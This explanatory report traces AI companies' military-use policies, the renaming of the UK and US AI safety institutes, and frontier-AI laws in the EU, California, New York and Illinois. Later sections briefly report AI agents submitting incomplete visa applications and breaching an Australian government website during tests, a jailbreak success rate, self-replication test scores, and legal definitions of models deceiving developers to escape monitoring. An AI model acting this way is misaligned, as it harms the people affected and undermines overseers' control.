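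*Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform* (Arroyo, 2025) lists writing documents and doing research among the suggested tasks for the platform. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, also said the software would help the military analyse video and imagery quickly, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Picks Google AI Platform for Its Millions of Employees* (2025). He pressed his staff to use it, writing in a message that "AI should be in your battle rhythm every single day" (Lopez, *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*).

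The Pentagon counted 1.7 million users in a workforce of about three million when it added ChatGPT and Grok at the end of August 2026, according to Fortune (2026). The Pentagon's count may include people who logged in only once.

### The companies' reasons and the replies

Google explained its 2025 revision by pointing to a global competition for leadership in AI. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, wrote that "democracies should lead in AI development" and that companies and governments with democratic values should build AI that supports national security. These reasons do not by themselves explain why Google had to drop its rule on weapons, since the old principles already allowed it to help the military with cybersecurity and much else. The argument also requires the premise that democracies will fall behind if their best AI companies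 stay out of weapons.

Companies also reason, though they tend to put it less bluntly, that refusing achieves nothing if a rival will supply the same thing. Google came close to this argument when it wrote that it would consider whether a project relied on "general purpose, widely-available technology". Employees had answered the argument seven years earlier in the Maven letter, which held that a company is responsible for what its own technology does. They did not accept the excuse that someone else would have done the work.

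The two arguments also conflict, because if rivals would supply an equally good model, one company's refusal does little harm to the country's defence. A company could consistently hold that its own model is slightly better than the alternatives, or that the danger lies in many companies refusing at once, but its case for selling would then be weaker than either argument alone suggests.

Anthropic had a third reason, that the military is better off with careful suppliers. It presented itself as a reliable supplier for sensitive work, according to *Pentagon awards Anthropic $200 million AI contract for national security* (2025). This is Anthropic's plan to raise standards by taking part, applied to military work. It might work if the supplier's limits bind the customer, and in 2025 they seemed to. TechSpot reported that OpenAI noted its contract required the Pentagon to follow OpenAI's usage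 policies. Early in 2026, however, the Pentagon demanded that suppliers permit "all lawful uses" of their models.

The award to xAI is evidence that the Pentagon was not rewarding caution. In September 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2025) objected that xAI's Grok had engaged in Holocaust denial, had called itself "MechaHitler", and did not appear to apply customary safety filters. Warren, a Democrat, cited a former Pentagon contracting official who said the xAI contract "came out of nowhere", when the Pentagon had been considering other companies for months. Warren was a political opponent of the administration, and a prototype contract is partly a way to find out whether a product is any good. But xAI's award had the same ceiling as Anthropic's, so Anthropic's reputation for caution did not bring it a larger award.

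### Whether one withdrawal led to the next

The order of the dates suggests, but does not prove, that each company gave way because the last one had. An invented example shows how that could happen. Suppose that refusing military work costs a company 2 in lost business. The refusal earns staff goodwill worth 3 if it keeps the technology out of military hands, but only 1 if a rival supplies it anyway. If the chance of a rival doing so is q, the goodwill is worth 3 − 2q on average, which exceeds the lost business only while q is below one half. Each company that drops its ban raises q for the others.

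The best evidence that something like this happened is in Google's criteria. By February 2025, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic were all willing to supply general-purpose models to the American military, and Google had just written that it would consider a technology's wide availability in its decisions. But Google had already listed whether a technology was "unique or more generally available" among its factors in 2018, and it had excluded weapons regardless. Neither OpenAI nor Google cited a rival's change of policy when it explained its own.

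The causal chain looks weak for the other companies. OpenAI acted first, while Google's exclusions were still in force. Meta and Anthropic made their announcements three days apart, too close for one to have caused the other. Anthropic also dates its earliest federal deployments to more than a year before July 2025, which puts them before Meta's exception.

A change in what the Pentagon wanted fits the dates better. In August 2023, five months before OpenAI rewrote its policy, the Pentagon set up Task Force Lima to study generative AI. The task force studied the technology for almost 18 months before endorsing further investment, according to Breaking Defense (2025).

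The technology had also changed. Maven needed special software for drone video, so in 2018 Google could refuse one contract and keep the rest of its business. A chatbot can draft a supply order as easily as it can summarise an intelligence report, so a company that barred all military use in 2024 would have given up millions of office workers as users, along with drone operators. This explains why OpenAI and Meta would want to narrow a blanket ban, but it explains less about Google, whose rule already allowed office work.

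Politics may partly explain why Google revised its principles when it did. AFP noted, in a report carried by Fortune (2025), that the revision came a few weeks after Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, attended Donald Trump's inauguration. Politics cannot explain the changes at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, which all came before Trump took office.

Growing demand from the Pentagon probably led all of these companies to reverse their positions, and the earlier reversals probably made Google's somewhat easier. A company that drops a ban after three rivals have started selling to the military attracts less anger than the first to do it, and its unhappy engineers have fewer other employers to turn to. That would also help explain why the pressure that worked in 2018 has since weakened. Google signed another Pentagon AI contract in 2026, and Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google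 to back off on military contracts*, judged that its employees now had limited leverage to stop it.

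## 2023 to 2026: Government priorities move from safety to security

While AI companies were dropping their limits on military work, governments were changing what they meant by AI safety. Much of the pressure behind the companies' safety frameworks had come from governments, so the shift could also change which dangers the companies worked on.

### Four summits

Britain called its November 2023 meeting at Bletchley Park the AI Safety Summit. The hosts of the next three summits dropped "safety" from the name, calling them the AI Seoul Summit, the AI Action Summit (held in Paris) and the AI Impact Summit (held in New Delhi).

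| Summit | Main subject of the statement | Who signed | Leading AI countries that did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Serious or catastrophic harm from the most capable models | 28 countries and the EU | None |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers' statement) | Severe risks and shared thresholds for them, along with innovation and inclusion | 27 countries and the EU | China |
| Paris, February 2025 | Open, inclusive and sustainable AI | About 60 countries | United States, Britain |
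| New Delhi, February 2026 | Spreading the benefits of AI | 86 countries and two international organisations | None |

The United States and Britain refused to sign in Paris for nearly opposite reasons. British officials said that the text was too vague about global governance and did not deal properly with national security. JD Vance, the American vice-president, attacked heavy regulation in his speech to the summit and said that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety".

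Both governments signed the undemanding declaration in New Delhi, as did China. According to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026), the governments called secure and trustworthy AI "foundational" but made no concrete commitments. Fortune's *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported that many participants had hoped the summit would help middle powers share in a technology dominated by a few American and Chinese companies. That was a reasonable aim for an Indian summit, so the change of subject since Bletchley partly reflects who was hosting. But the governments that signed in New Delhi, about three times as many as in Seoul, also promised less.

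### Two institutes with new names

Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes around the time of the Bletchley summit. On 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit ended, Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute (AISI). Kyle (2025), then the technology secretary, told the chair of Parliament's science committee that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks "with security implications".

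The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on 3 June 2025. In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations" had been used "under the guise of national security" and promised that these standards would no longer limit innovators.

| | Old remit | New remit |
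|---|---|---|
| Britain: risks to study | All risks, from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud, child sexual abuse images |
| Britain: partners named at the launch | Other governments, companies, researchers | Also the defence ministry's laboratory, the Home Office and the national security community |
| United States: risks to study | Risks to national security, public safety and individual rights | "Demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and hidden flaws in adversaries' AI |
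| United States: work abroad | Cooperation with other countries' safety institutes | Guarding against "burdensome" foreign regulation and securing American dominance of AI standards |

The UK government's press release *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* quoted Kyle as saying that the institute's work "won't change", but also announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Both statements can be true only if the institute had done little about bias before. eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* contrasted the new remit with the 2023 promise to explore every kind of risk.

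The press release does not mention loss of control, but it was still part of the institute's work. Ten days later, ministers told Parliament in a written statement that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them, and that the institute would be critical to dealing with these risks (reproduced in Parallel Parliament, 2025).

The American change went further. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities, Not Semantics*, saw a pivot from long-term risk and public accountability to innovation, speed and global competitiveness. Lutnick's list supports this reading, since it made a body set up to study AI's dangers responsible for opposing other countries' rules. Companies still dealt with the institute by choice, and Lutnick called it a place where people "voluntarily go" (Washington AI Network, *Commerce Secretary Lutnick Announces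 New Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, 2025).

### The AI Action Plan

The White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* in July 2025. Its three parts covered faster innovation, more data centres and power, and American leadership abroad. Under the plan, the government would remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its main guide to managing AI risk. Federal agencies would buy language models only from developers whose systems were free from "top-down ideological bias".

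But the plan also contained a fair amount of what AI safety researchers had been asking for, though the administration had stopped using the word "safety" for most of it. It called for research on interpretability, control and robustness, for CAISI to test frontier models for cyber and weapons risks, and for screening of customers who order synthetic DNA. Its argument for the research was partly military. Developers often cannot explain why a model does what it does, which, according to the plan, makes advanced AI hard to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake.

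### What the institutes test for now

The British institute's published work changed less than its press release suggested. Its research agenda of May 2025 included cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, and criminal misuse, but also systems that act on their own, AI's influence on people, and society's resilience to AI. The last two overlap with its earlier work on "societal impacts". The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 put models' success rate on tests of skills needed for self-replication at 5% in 2023 and 60% in 2025.

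In October 2026, the AI Security Institute's website featured a large study, published in *Science*, of how AI models influence people's political opinions. The study found that the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Yet TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity* had listed misinformation and effects on society among the subjects covered by "safety" but not by "security". The website also featured a cyber evaluation, in which recent open models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, that gap had been six to ten months.

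By then loss of control had become one of the institute's most prominent subjects. In November its directors warned in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee it, though they said they were highly uncertain. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, they also wrote that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. The loss of oversight they described is close to the most extreme risk in the 2023 remit. Bias is the clearest example of a subject that lost priority in Britain.

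CAISI's best-known evaluation, from September 2025, shows how the American work changed. It compared models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, with American ones. When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, which tricks a model into ignoring its rules, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also measured how often the models repeated misleading claims from the Chinese Communist Party. It was therefore still testing for misinformation and political bias, but as a form of foreign influence and in a competitor's products.

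The American institute has since stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). It may well be testing for the right things, but outsiders can no longer check. By November 2026 the government had renamed it again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, using President Trump's preferred term for AI. It had no permanent head, and two former officials said that its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its annual budget of $10 million was about an eighth of the British institute's.

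Incidents in 2026 brought the control of AI systems back into American policy through another body, the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump set up in October. The conservative site RedState reported in *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026) that the force had commissioned a study of cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". The force's own report must also cover civil liberties, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. One of its three vice chairs is Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief.

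### The case that security was always the point

When the British institute was renamed, its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security "from the start". There is good evidence for this. Risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology were already among those that most concerned governments at Bletchley, and the first Responsible Scaling Policy was largely about weapons and self-replication. The American institute formed a task force with the Pentagon, the Energy Department and other agencies in November 2024, while Joe Biden was still president.

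Some of the tests also need experts whom only governments employ. A company can ask a model how to make a nerve agent, but it may need a defence chemist to judge whether the answer would work, and some of the relevant knowledge is classified.

The argument that security agencies bring better access to models is weaker. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the British institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release. But they point out that it has no legal power to make a company share a model and relies on the companies' goodwill, as it did before it was renamed.

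### The safety co-option argument

Critics think that the word "safety" changed meaning in a way that suits people who want to sell AI to armed forces. The AI Now Institute objected to the British institute's new partnership with the defence ministry's laboratory. In the *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025), it saw the government turning towards the use of frontier AI in defence, and warned that such systems were vulnerable to cyberattack. (The British announcement described the partnership as a way to assess AI's risks, which is not the same as preparing it for military use.)

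Two months later, AI Now researchers Khlaaf and West (2025) made the full argument in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*. They start with Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped found the analysis of nuclear risk. Starr separated the engineers' job of estimating how likely a system is to hurt people from society's job of deciding how much of that risk to accept. For nuclear power, he recommended an upper limit of 100 deaths a year per million people. Khlaaf and West argue that in a democracy, engineers should not do both jobs.

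No public body has set such a limit for AI. Khlaaf and West say that AI companies and AI safety organisations have therefore set their own, and have used the supposed race with China and speculative talk of existential risk to justify adopting AI quickly.

Khlaaf and West then accuse these groups of "safety revisionism", keeping the vocabulary of safety engineering while changing what the words mean. In engineering, safety is about whether a system will cause harm in a particular use. AI developers often use the word for a model's intentions, or for what a criminal could do with it. A safety case is traditionally a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated purpose and setting. Khlaaf and West object that Google DeepMind's framework treats safety cases as a way to set targets, when their purpose is to show that a system meets existing ones. Red-teaming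 once meant staging an attack to test whether an organisation could detect and respond to it, rather than probing a model for harmful answers.

Khlaaf and West argue that a military official may hear familiar words and assume that the familiar checks have been done. The official could then approve a system based on general tests of ability, and it could fail in combat or give an enemy a way in. Because military standards influence civilian ones, the lower standard may later spread to power grids or policing. Khlaaf and West also think this loose use of "safety" made Vance's remark possible. He contrasted safety with building reliable power plants, although making power plants reliable is a large part of what safety engineers do.

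### Testing the argument against military standards

The Pentagon has had a standard for this kind of work, MIL-STD-882, since 1969. Engineers list the ways a system could cause unintended harm, rate each by severity and probability, and reduce the risks as far as they can. A named official must then accept the remaining risk, and a higher risk needs a more senior official. For software, the required rigour depends on how much control the program has and how bad a failure would be. Engineers must test the most critical software and also analyse its design and code.

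Suppose officers use a language model to translate intercepted messages when they choose targets. One hazard is a mistranslation that leads them to bomb a family home. The standard would require an estimate of how often that could happen, and probably a safeguard such as a second translator. Khlaaf and West are clearly right that neither the model's score on a general knowledge test nor a finding that it refuses to help with nerve agents would provide that estimate.

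The paper also cites a demanding numerical standard, the safety integrity levels used in industrial safety engineering. A level 1 safeguard may fail in 1% to 10% of the cases where it is needed, while a level 3 safeguard may fail at most once in 1,000. Showing with 95% confidence, by testing alone, that a safeguard meets the level 3 limit would take about 3,000 realistic trials without a failure. (A safeguard with a true failure rate of one in 1,000 would pass that many trials with probability 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5%.) A new version of the model might require repeating the trials. Developers' frameworks do not require comparable testing.

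The military standard, MIL-STD-882, fits other parts of the argument less well. Officials in the Pentagon's own chain of command accept the risk without public deliberation about each system, which is not the democratic process that Khlaaf and West describe. The standard does keep the decision away from the supplier, which is perhaps the more important half of Starr's principle.

They also offer little evidence that the companies' frameworks have replaced military standards. Their main example is Task Force Lima, the Pentagon's study of generative AI, which they say took a "capabilities evaluation" approach and led to a unit for rapid experiments with few published details about testing. They do not identify a weapon or targeting system that the Pentagon approved because of a developer's safety case. At least one senior official was not misled, since they quote the Navy's chief information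 officer warning that commercial models were "not recommended for operational use cases".

The frameworks were mostly meant to find dangers that a hazard analysis can miss. A hazard analysis of a translation tool would not reveal that the same model could help a terrorist make a pathogen, because that is not a failure of the tool. Governments need both kinds of test. Later events have also weakened Khlaaf and West's dismissal of AI autonomy as speculative. Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during tests between May and August 2026, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), and an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government website. But these cases also partly support their argument, because developers who cannot contain a model during a test are poorly placed to vouch for it in a war.

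The charge about civil rights has stronger support than the charge about reliability. Britain explicitly excluded bias from its institute's remit, and the Trump administration dropped individual rights from the American institute's. Neither institute had been setting reliability standards for weapons, so renaming them did not remove any. Much of the new American remit also seems designed for companies that sell AI, whether or not their customers are military.

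### Researchers and funders

It is harder to show that researchers' priorities changed too, although US officials tried to change them. WIRED reported in March 2025 that new instructions to researchers working with the American institute had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them, and had added a request to reduce "ideological bias". The instructions are good evidence of what the government wanted, but not of what the researchers then did.

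In Britain, funding for older safety questions grew after the renaming. In July 2025 the institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £15 million for research into making AI systems behave as their developers intend, with contributions from companies, charities and the Canadian government. Open Philanthropy, a large private funder of AI safety, had invited applications for about $40 million of technical research that February, a week before the renaming. These cases show that some important funders kept supporting safety research, but not whether researchers who depend on government grants gradually moved away from it.

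The British government gave the institute an extra £120 million in its October 2026 budget and set aside £165 million for biosecurity, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). Another £40 million will pay for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate AI agents that go rogue, which most people in 2023 would have called a safety problem.

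## 2022 to 2026: Whether competing jurisdictions raised the legal standard

The safety institutes could only ask companies to cooperate. Between 2024 and 2026, the European Union and three American states passed laws that bind developers of the most capable models. If the second claim about a race to the top is right, each of these laws should have made the next one stricter.

### A forecast from 2022

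The European Commission proposed an AI Act in April 2021. In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) tried to predict whether its rules would spread beyond the EU. The legal scholar Anu Bradford had named this kind of spread the Brussels effect. Siegmann and Anderljung distinguished a de facto effect, in which companies follow EU rules even in countries that don't require it, from a de jure effect, in which other governments pass similar rules.

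A company facing a new EU rule first decides whether to stay in Europe, and then whether to sell its European version everywhere or maintain two. Siegmann and Anderljung thought five conditions would favour a single version:

- The EU market is large and multinational companies supply it.
- The EU's rules are stricter than other countries' in at least some respects.
- The EU has the expertise to write workable rules and the capacity to enforce them.
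- Customers and suppliers do not react much to the changes in price and quality.
- Keeping two versions costs more than selling the compliant one everywhere.

An invented example illustrates the last condition. Suppose a company would earn 100 outside Europe from a version that does not comply with EU rules, and 97 from the compliant version, which also costs 2 more to supply. If maintaining a second version costs 8, the company earns 95 there with one version and 92 with two, so it sells the compliant one everywhere. If the second version costs only 3, the company earns 97 by keeping both, so it sells the compliant one only in Europe.

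Siegmann and Anderljung expected a de facto effect for medical devices and some software for managing workers, and for rules on risk management, record-keeping and cybersecurity. They thought it less likely for credit scoring and government systems, which companies tend to build for one country. They considered it plausible for foundation models, the general-purpose models from which developers build other products, if compliance meant changing a model early in its training. By contrast, a label telling users that they are talking to a chatbot is cheap to add in one market and leave out in another.

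They described four ways EU rules could enter foreign law. Governments might copy them, adopt them through international bodies, or accept them as a condition of trade. Or companies that already complied might lobby for the same rules at home, as in Vogel's California effect. This last route is common for American rules, but they knew of only one EU example, a scheme for environmental management. They thought California might plausibly copy EU rules but that the US federal government was unlikely to.

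### Europe's rules for general-purpose models

The final AI Act, adopted in 2024, added duties for general-purpose models that the Commission had not proposed. Since 2 August 2025, developers have had to document new models, help businesses that build on the models understand them, and publish a summary of the training data. The act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk". Its developer must also test it, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

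A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how to meet these duties. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed it. Meta refused, complaining of legal uncertainty and of measures that went beyond the act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, not the ones on transparency and copyright. Companies that do not sign must still obey the act and demonstrate compliance another way.

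Under the safety chapter, a developer decides in advance how much risk is acceptable and continues development or releases the model only if it stays within that limit. This resembles the Seoul promise and has the same weakness, because each company sets its own limit. But the developer must now give its framework to the Commission. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to demand information, evaluate a model itself, impose fines, and require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model in Europe. These powers are the closest any of these laws comes to a compulsory pause, although the developer could still train or sell a withdrawn model outside Europe.

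Conditions look favorable for a de facto effect on frontier models. A developer that tests a model for help with biological weapons has tested the same model it sells in Texas, so it saves almost nothing by confining the precaution to Europe. Siegmann and Anderljung estimated that the EU accounted for at least 15% of the world AI market, which gives companies a reason to keep selling there. But it is hard to show that the act caused any particular precaution, because most of the signatories already had frameworks and California introduced similar duties within months.

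For other AI systems the forecast remains largely untested. It was made most confidently about "high-risk" systems, such as those used in medical devices and hiring. The requirements for these systems were due to take effect in August 2026. The Commission had estimated that they would add 6–10% to the cost of developing such systems, and a study it commissioned estimated up to 17%. In July 2026 an amending law called the Digital Omnibus postponed the requirements to December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI in products that already had safety rules. The technical standards that companies needed were late, which is a legitimate reason for delay. The Commission also wanted to reduce the burden on European business, as one would expect if competition with less regulated countries were lowering standards.

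### California's two attempts

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold. Developers would have had to write a safety protocol, be able to shut a model down, hire an outside auditor every year and report incidents within 72 hours. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected that it singled out the largest models and said smaller ones used in risky settings could be just as dangerous.

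A year later Newsom signed SB 53, also written by Senator Scott Wiener. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) traces key elements of the law to a report by an expert group that Newsom had convened, and notes that it mirrored a bill New York's legislature had already passed. Under the law's text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), the heaviest duties fall on "large frontier developers", which have trained or started training a model using more than 10^26 operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

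Since January 2026 each of these companies has had to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover ten subjects, including capability thresholds, the security of model weights, and dangers from models used only internally. When a company releases a model, it must summarise its risk assessments and say how far outsiders took part. It must also send the state regular, confidential summaries of the risks from internal use. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

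In its findings, California's legislature wrote that the major developers had already made publishing a framework "an industry best practice", but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. This is fairly direct evidence that the voluntary frameworks led to law, as Amodei had hoped in 2023. It also suggests that the companies and New York's bill influenced California more than the European Union did.

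SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy set the threshold at thousands of deaths, so the law covers much smaller disasters. But the law excludes lawful activity by the federal government and does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, so it does not cover most of the military uses that Google once ruled out.

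The duty to report incidents is also narrow. A developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", but theft of a model or loss of control counts only if someone is injured or killed, or if a catastrophe follows. Deception can count without such harm, but only if the model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. An agent that broke into a government website without hurting anyone would probably not qualify unless it had also deceived its developer in this way.

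### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, three months before California enacted SB 53. The legislature's version barred large developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it applied to companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing power for training.

Governor Kathy Hochul wanted changes to New York's RAISE Act that the technology industry had lobbied for, according to *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety*. She said the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it, and signed the amendments in March 2026. MultiState's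 *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that text from California's law replaced much of the original.

The amendments to New York's RAISE Act removed the rule against deployment. They also cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one. Hochul reportedly preferred a flat $1 million, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The amendments also adopted California's test for a large developer, which is $500 million in revenue. A start-up that spends $400 million on a model but has no revenue therefore no longer counts as a large developer.

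New York still went further than California in some ways, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours. Large developers must file an ownership statement with a new state office, renew it every two years, and help pay for the office. The office can write further rules, so New York may be able to tighten its reporting requirements without another legislative vote. But New York has no counterpart to California's protection for employees who report dangers. The law takes effect in January 2027.

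Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315. Where the similar California and New York laws differed, Illinois legislators generally chose the tougher provision, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). They combined New York's 72-hour deadline and larger fines for repeat violations with California's protection for whistleblowers.

Illinois legislators also added a yearly outside audit, which neither of the other states requires. The text they considered, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, bars the developer and the auditor from holding a financial interest in each other and bars payment that depends on the audit's result. The auditor must see unredacted versions of what the company has published, and the company must then publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days. The law firm Cooley (2026)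 describes this as a move from making companies document how they manage risk to making them show that their procedures work.

The auditor judges only whether a company has substantially complied with the law's section on frameworks and disclosure, so a company could pass by faithfully following a weak framework. The company also chooses and pays the auditor, as companies do in financial accounting, where the arrangement has a mixed record. The first audits are not due until 2028, but other governments are already interested. Virginia has told its officials to study a system of independent verification organisations, DLA Piper reports.

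### Whether the later laws were stricter

| | California SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | California SB 53 (2025) | New York RAISE (amended 2026) | Illinois SB 315 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main test for coverage | Model cost over $100 million to train | Developer's revenue over $500 million | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 |
| Ban on releasing a model at unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No | No |
| Yearly outside audit | From 2026 | No | No | From 2028 |
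| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of the computing power used for training, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Whether the legal standard rose depends on the starting point. Among the enacted laws, Illinois's is stricter than New York's, and New York's is stricter than California's on most points other than whistleblowers. But all three are weaker than the bill Newsom vetoed, and New York's is weaker than the one its own legislature passed. Illinois brought back the yearly audit that California had rejected two years earlier, with a start date two years later, but no state brought back the ban on release.

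A developer that sells the same model nationwide will have to satisfy the strictest version of each rule. It will report within 72 hours because New York and Illinois require it, and customers in Ohio will be able to read the audit report that Illinois requires it to publish. Through Vogel's mechanism, one ambitious state can therefore raise the standard in practice for most of the country, whether or not other legislatures act.

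The fines are small for companies of this size. A developer with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. The European maximum for the same company would be $600 million. SB 1047's penalties would have started at just over $10 million for the cheapest model it covered. However, they would have applied only to violations that caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety.

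State law made several voluntary practices mandatory, including safety frameworks, capability thresholds and reports on new models. SB 53 also forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which should make it harder for a careless company to pass as careful. The pledge to pause remained voluntary. A developer must explain how it reviews its safeguards when deciding whether to release a model, but the law does not require a particular decision.

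A developer that promised in its framework to pause, and then did not, would violate SB 53. It could avoid this by changing the framework first, since the law requires only that it publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law may even discourage strong promises, because a company risks a fine if it writes "we will stop training" and carries on, but very little if it writes "we will consider appropriate measures." Competition is the more obvious reason leading developers had weakened or dropped their pause pledges by July 2026, but the law gave them no incentive to keep the stronger wording.

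### What companies said and what they lobbied for

In May 2023 Sam Altman told American senators that the government should consider licensing powerful AI models. The following year OpenAI opposed California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, arguing that such rules should come from the federal government. Google and Meta also opposed it, while Elon Musk, who owns xAI, supported it. Anthropic first asked California to let the state enforce the law only after harm had occurred. After legislators narrowed the bill, Dario Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that its benefits probably outweighed its costs, but he did not endorse it.

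In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to shield companies from state AI laws if they voluntarily cooperated with the federal government. One can sincerely prefer a national rule to a Californian one, but this proposal would have removed the state rules without replacing them with a binding national one.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 shortly before it passed. OpenAI asked California to treat a company as compliant if it had signed the EU's Code of Practice or a testing agreement with a federal agency. California mostly declined, though SB 53 lets a federal standard replace its incident-reporting rules if the state finds that standard at least as strict. The law does not accept the EU's code as a substitute for any of its requirements.

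A similar idea appeared in Illinois in February 2026, in a different bill from the one Pritzker signed. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a developer that published a safety protocol and a transparency report would not be liable for critical harms unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly. It could meet the publication requirement by agreeing to follow the EU's requirements or by making a suitable agreement with a federal agency. Siegmann and Anderljung had imagined companies carrying European rules abroad and making other countries' laws stricter, but under this bill, agreeing to follow European rules would have helped protect a merely negligent company from liability in Illinois.

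Anthropic was less supportive of New York's bill. In June 2025 its co-founder Jack Clark wrote that key definitions were unclear, that the 72-hour reporting deadline was too short, and that multi-million-dollar fines for technical violations could threaten smaller companies. Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor in the Assembly, called this scaremongering. He said the bill covered only companies spending over $100 million on computing power, and that financial firms in New York already had to report cyber incidents within 72 hours. Bores had the stronger argument about small companies. Clark's worry about vague definitions was more reasonable, and Hochul later made a similar complaint. After she signed the act with its amendments agreed, Anthropic and OpenAI expressed support for it.

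Anthropic lobbied more consistently with its public position than OpenAI did. Doing so also suited the company, because SB 53 mostly requires what Anthropic already did. The law therefore placed little new burden on it and brought its less careful rivals closer to its level. Anthropic was more hesitant about SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act, under which a state could have judged a release too dangerous and penalised the developer.

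### Attempts to override the states

Congress can override state laws with federal ones, a power called preemption. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Amodei publicly opposed the moratorium, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. A second attempt, through that year's defence bill, also failed.

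President Trump then signed an executive order in December 2025 to limit state regulation of AI. It directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that kept laws the administration considered burdensome. The order could not repeal any state's law. Trump argued that companies facing 50 different sets of rules would lose the lead to China.

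The argument has some force against the hundreds of state bills on subjects such as hiring and chatbots, but it is much weaker against the laws on frontier models. California, New York and Illinois use the same computing threshold, the same revenue threshold and nearly the same framework, and Morrison Foerster thought New York's amendments might make it easier for companies to comply in several states. All three also leave room for a federal incident-reporting standard. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that in Illinois a federal regime qualifies only if it includes independent audits.

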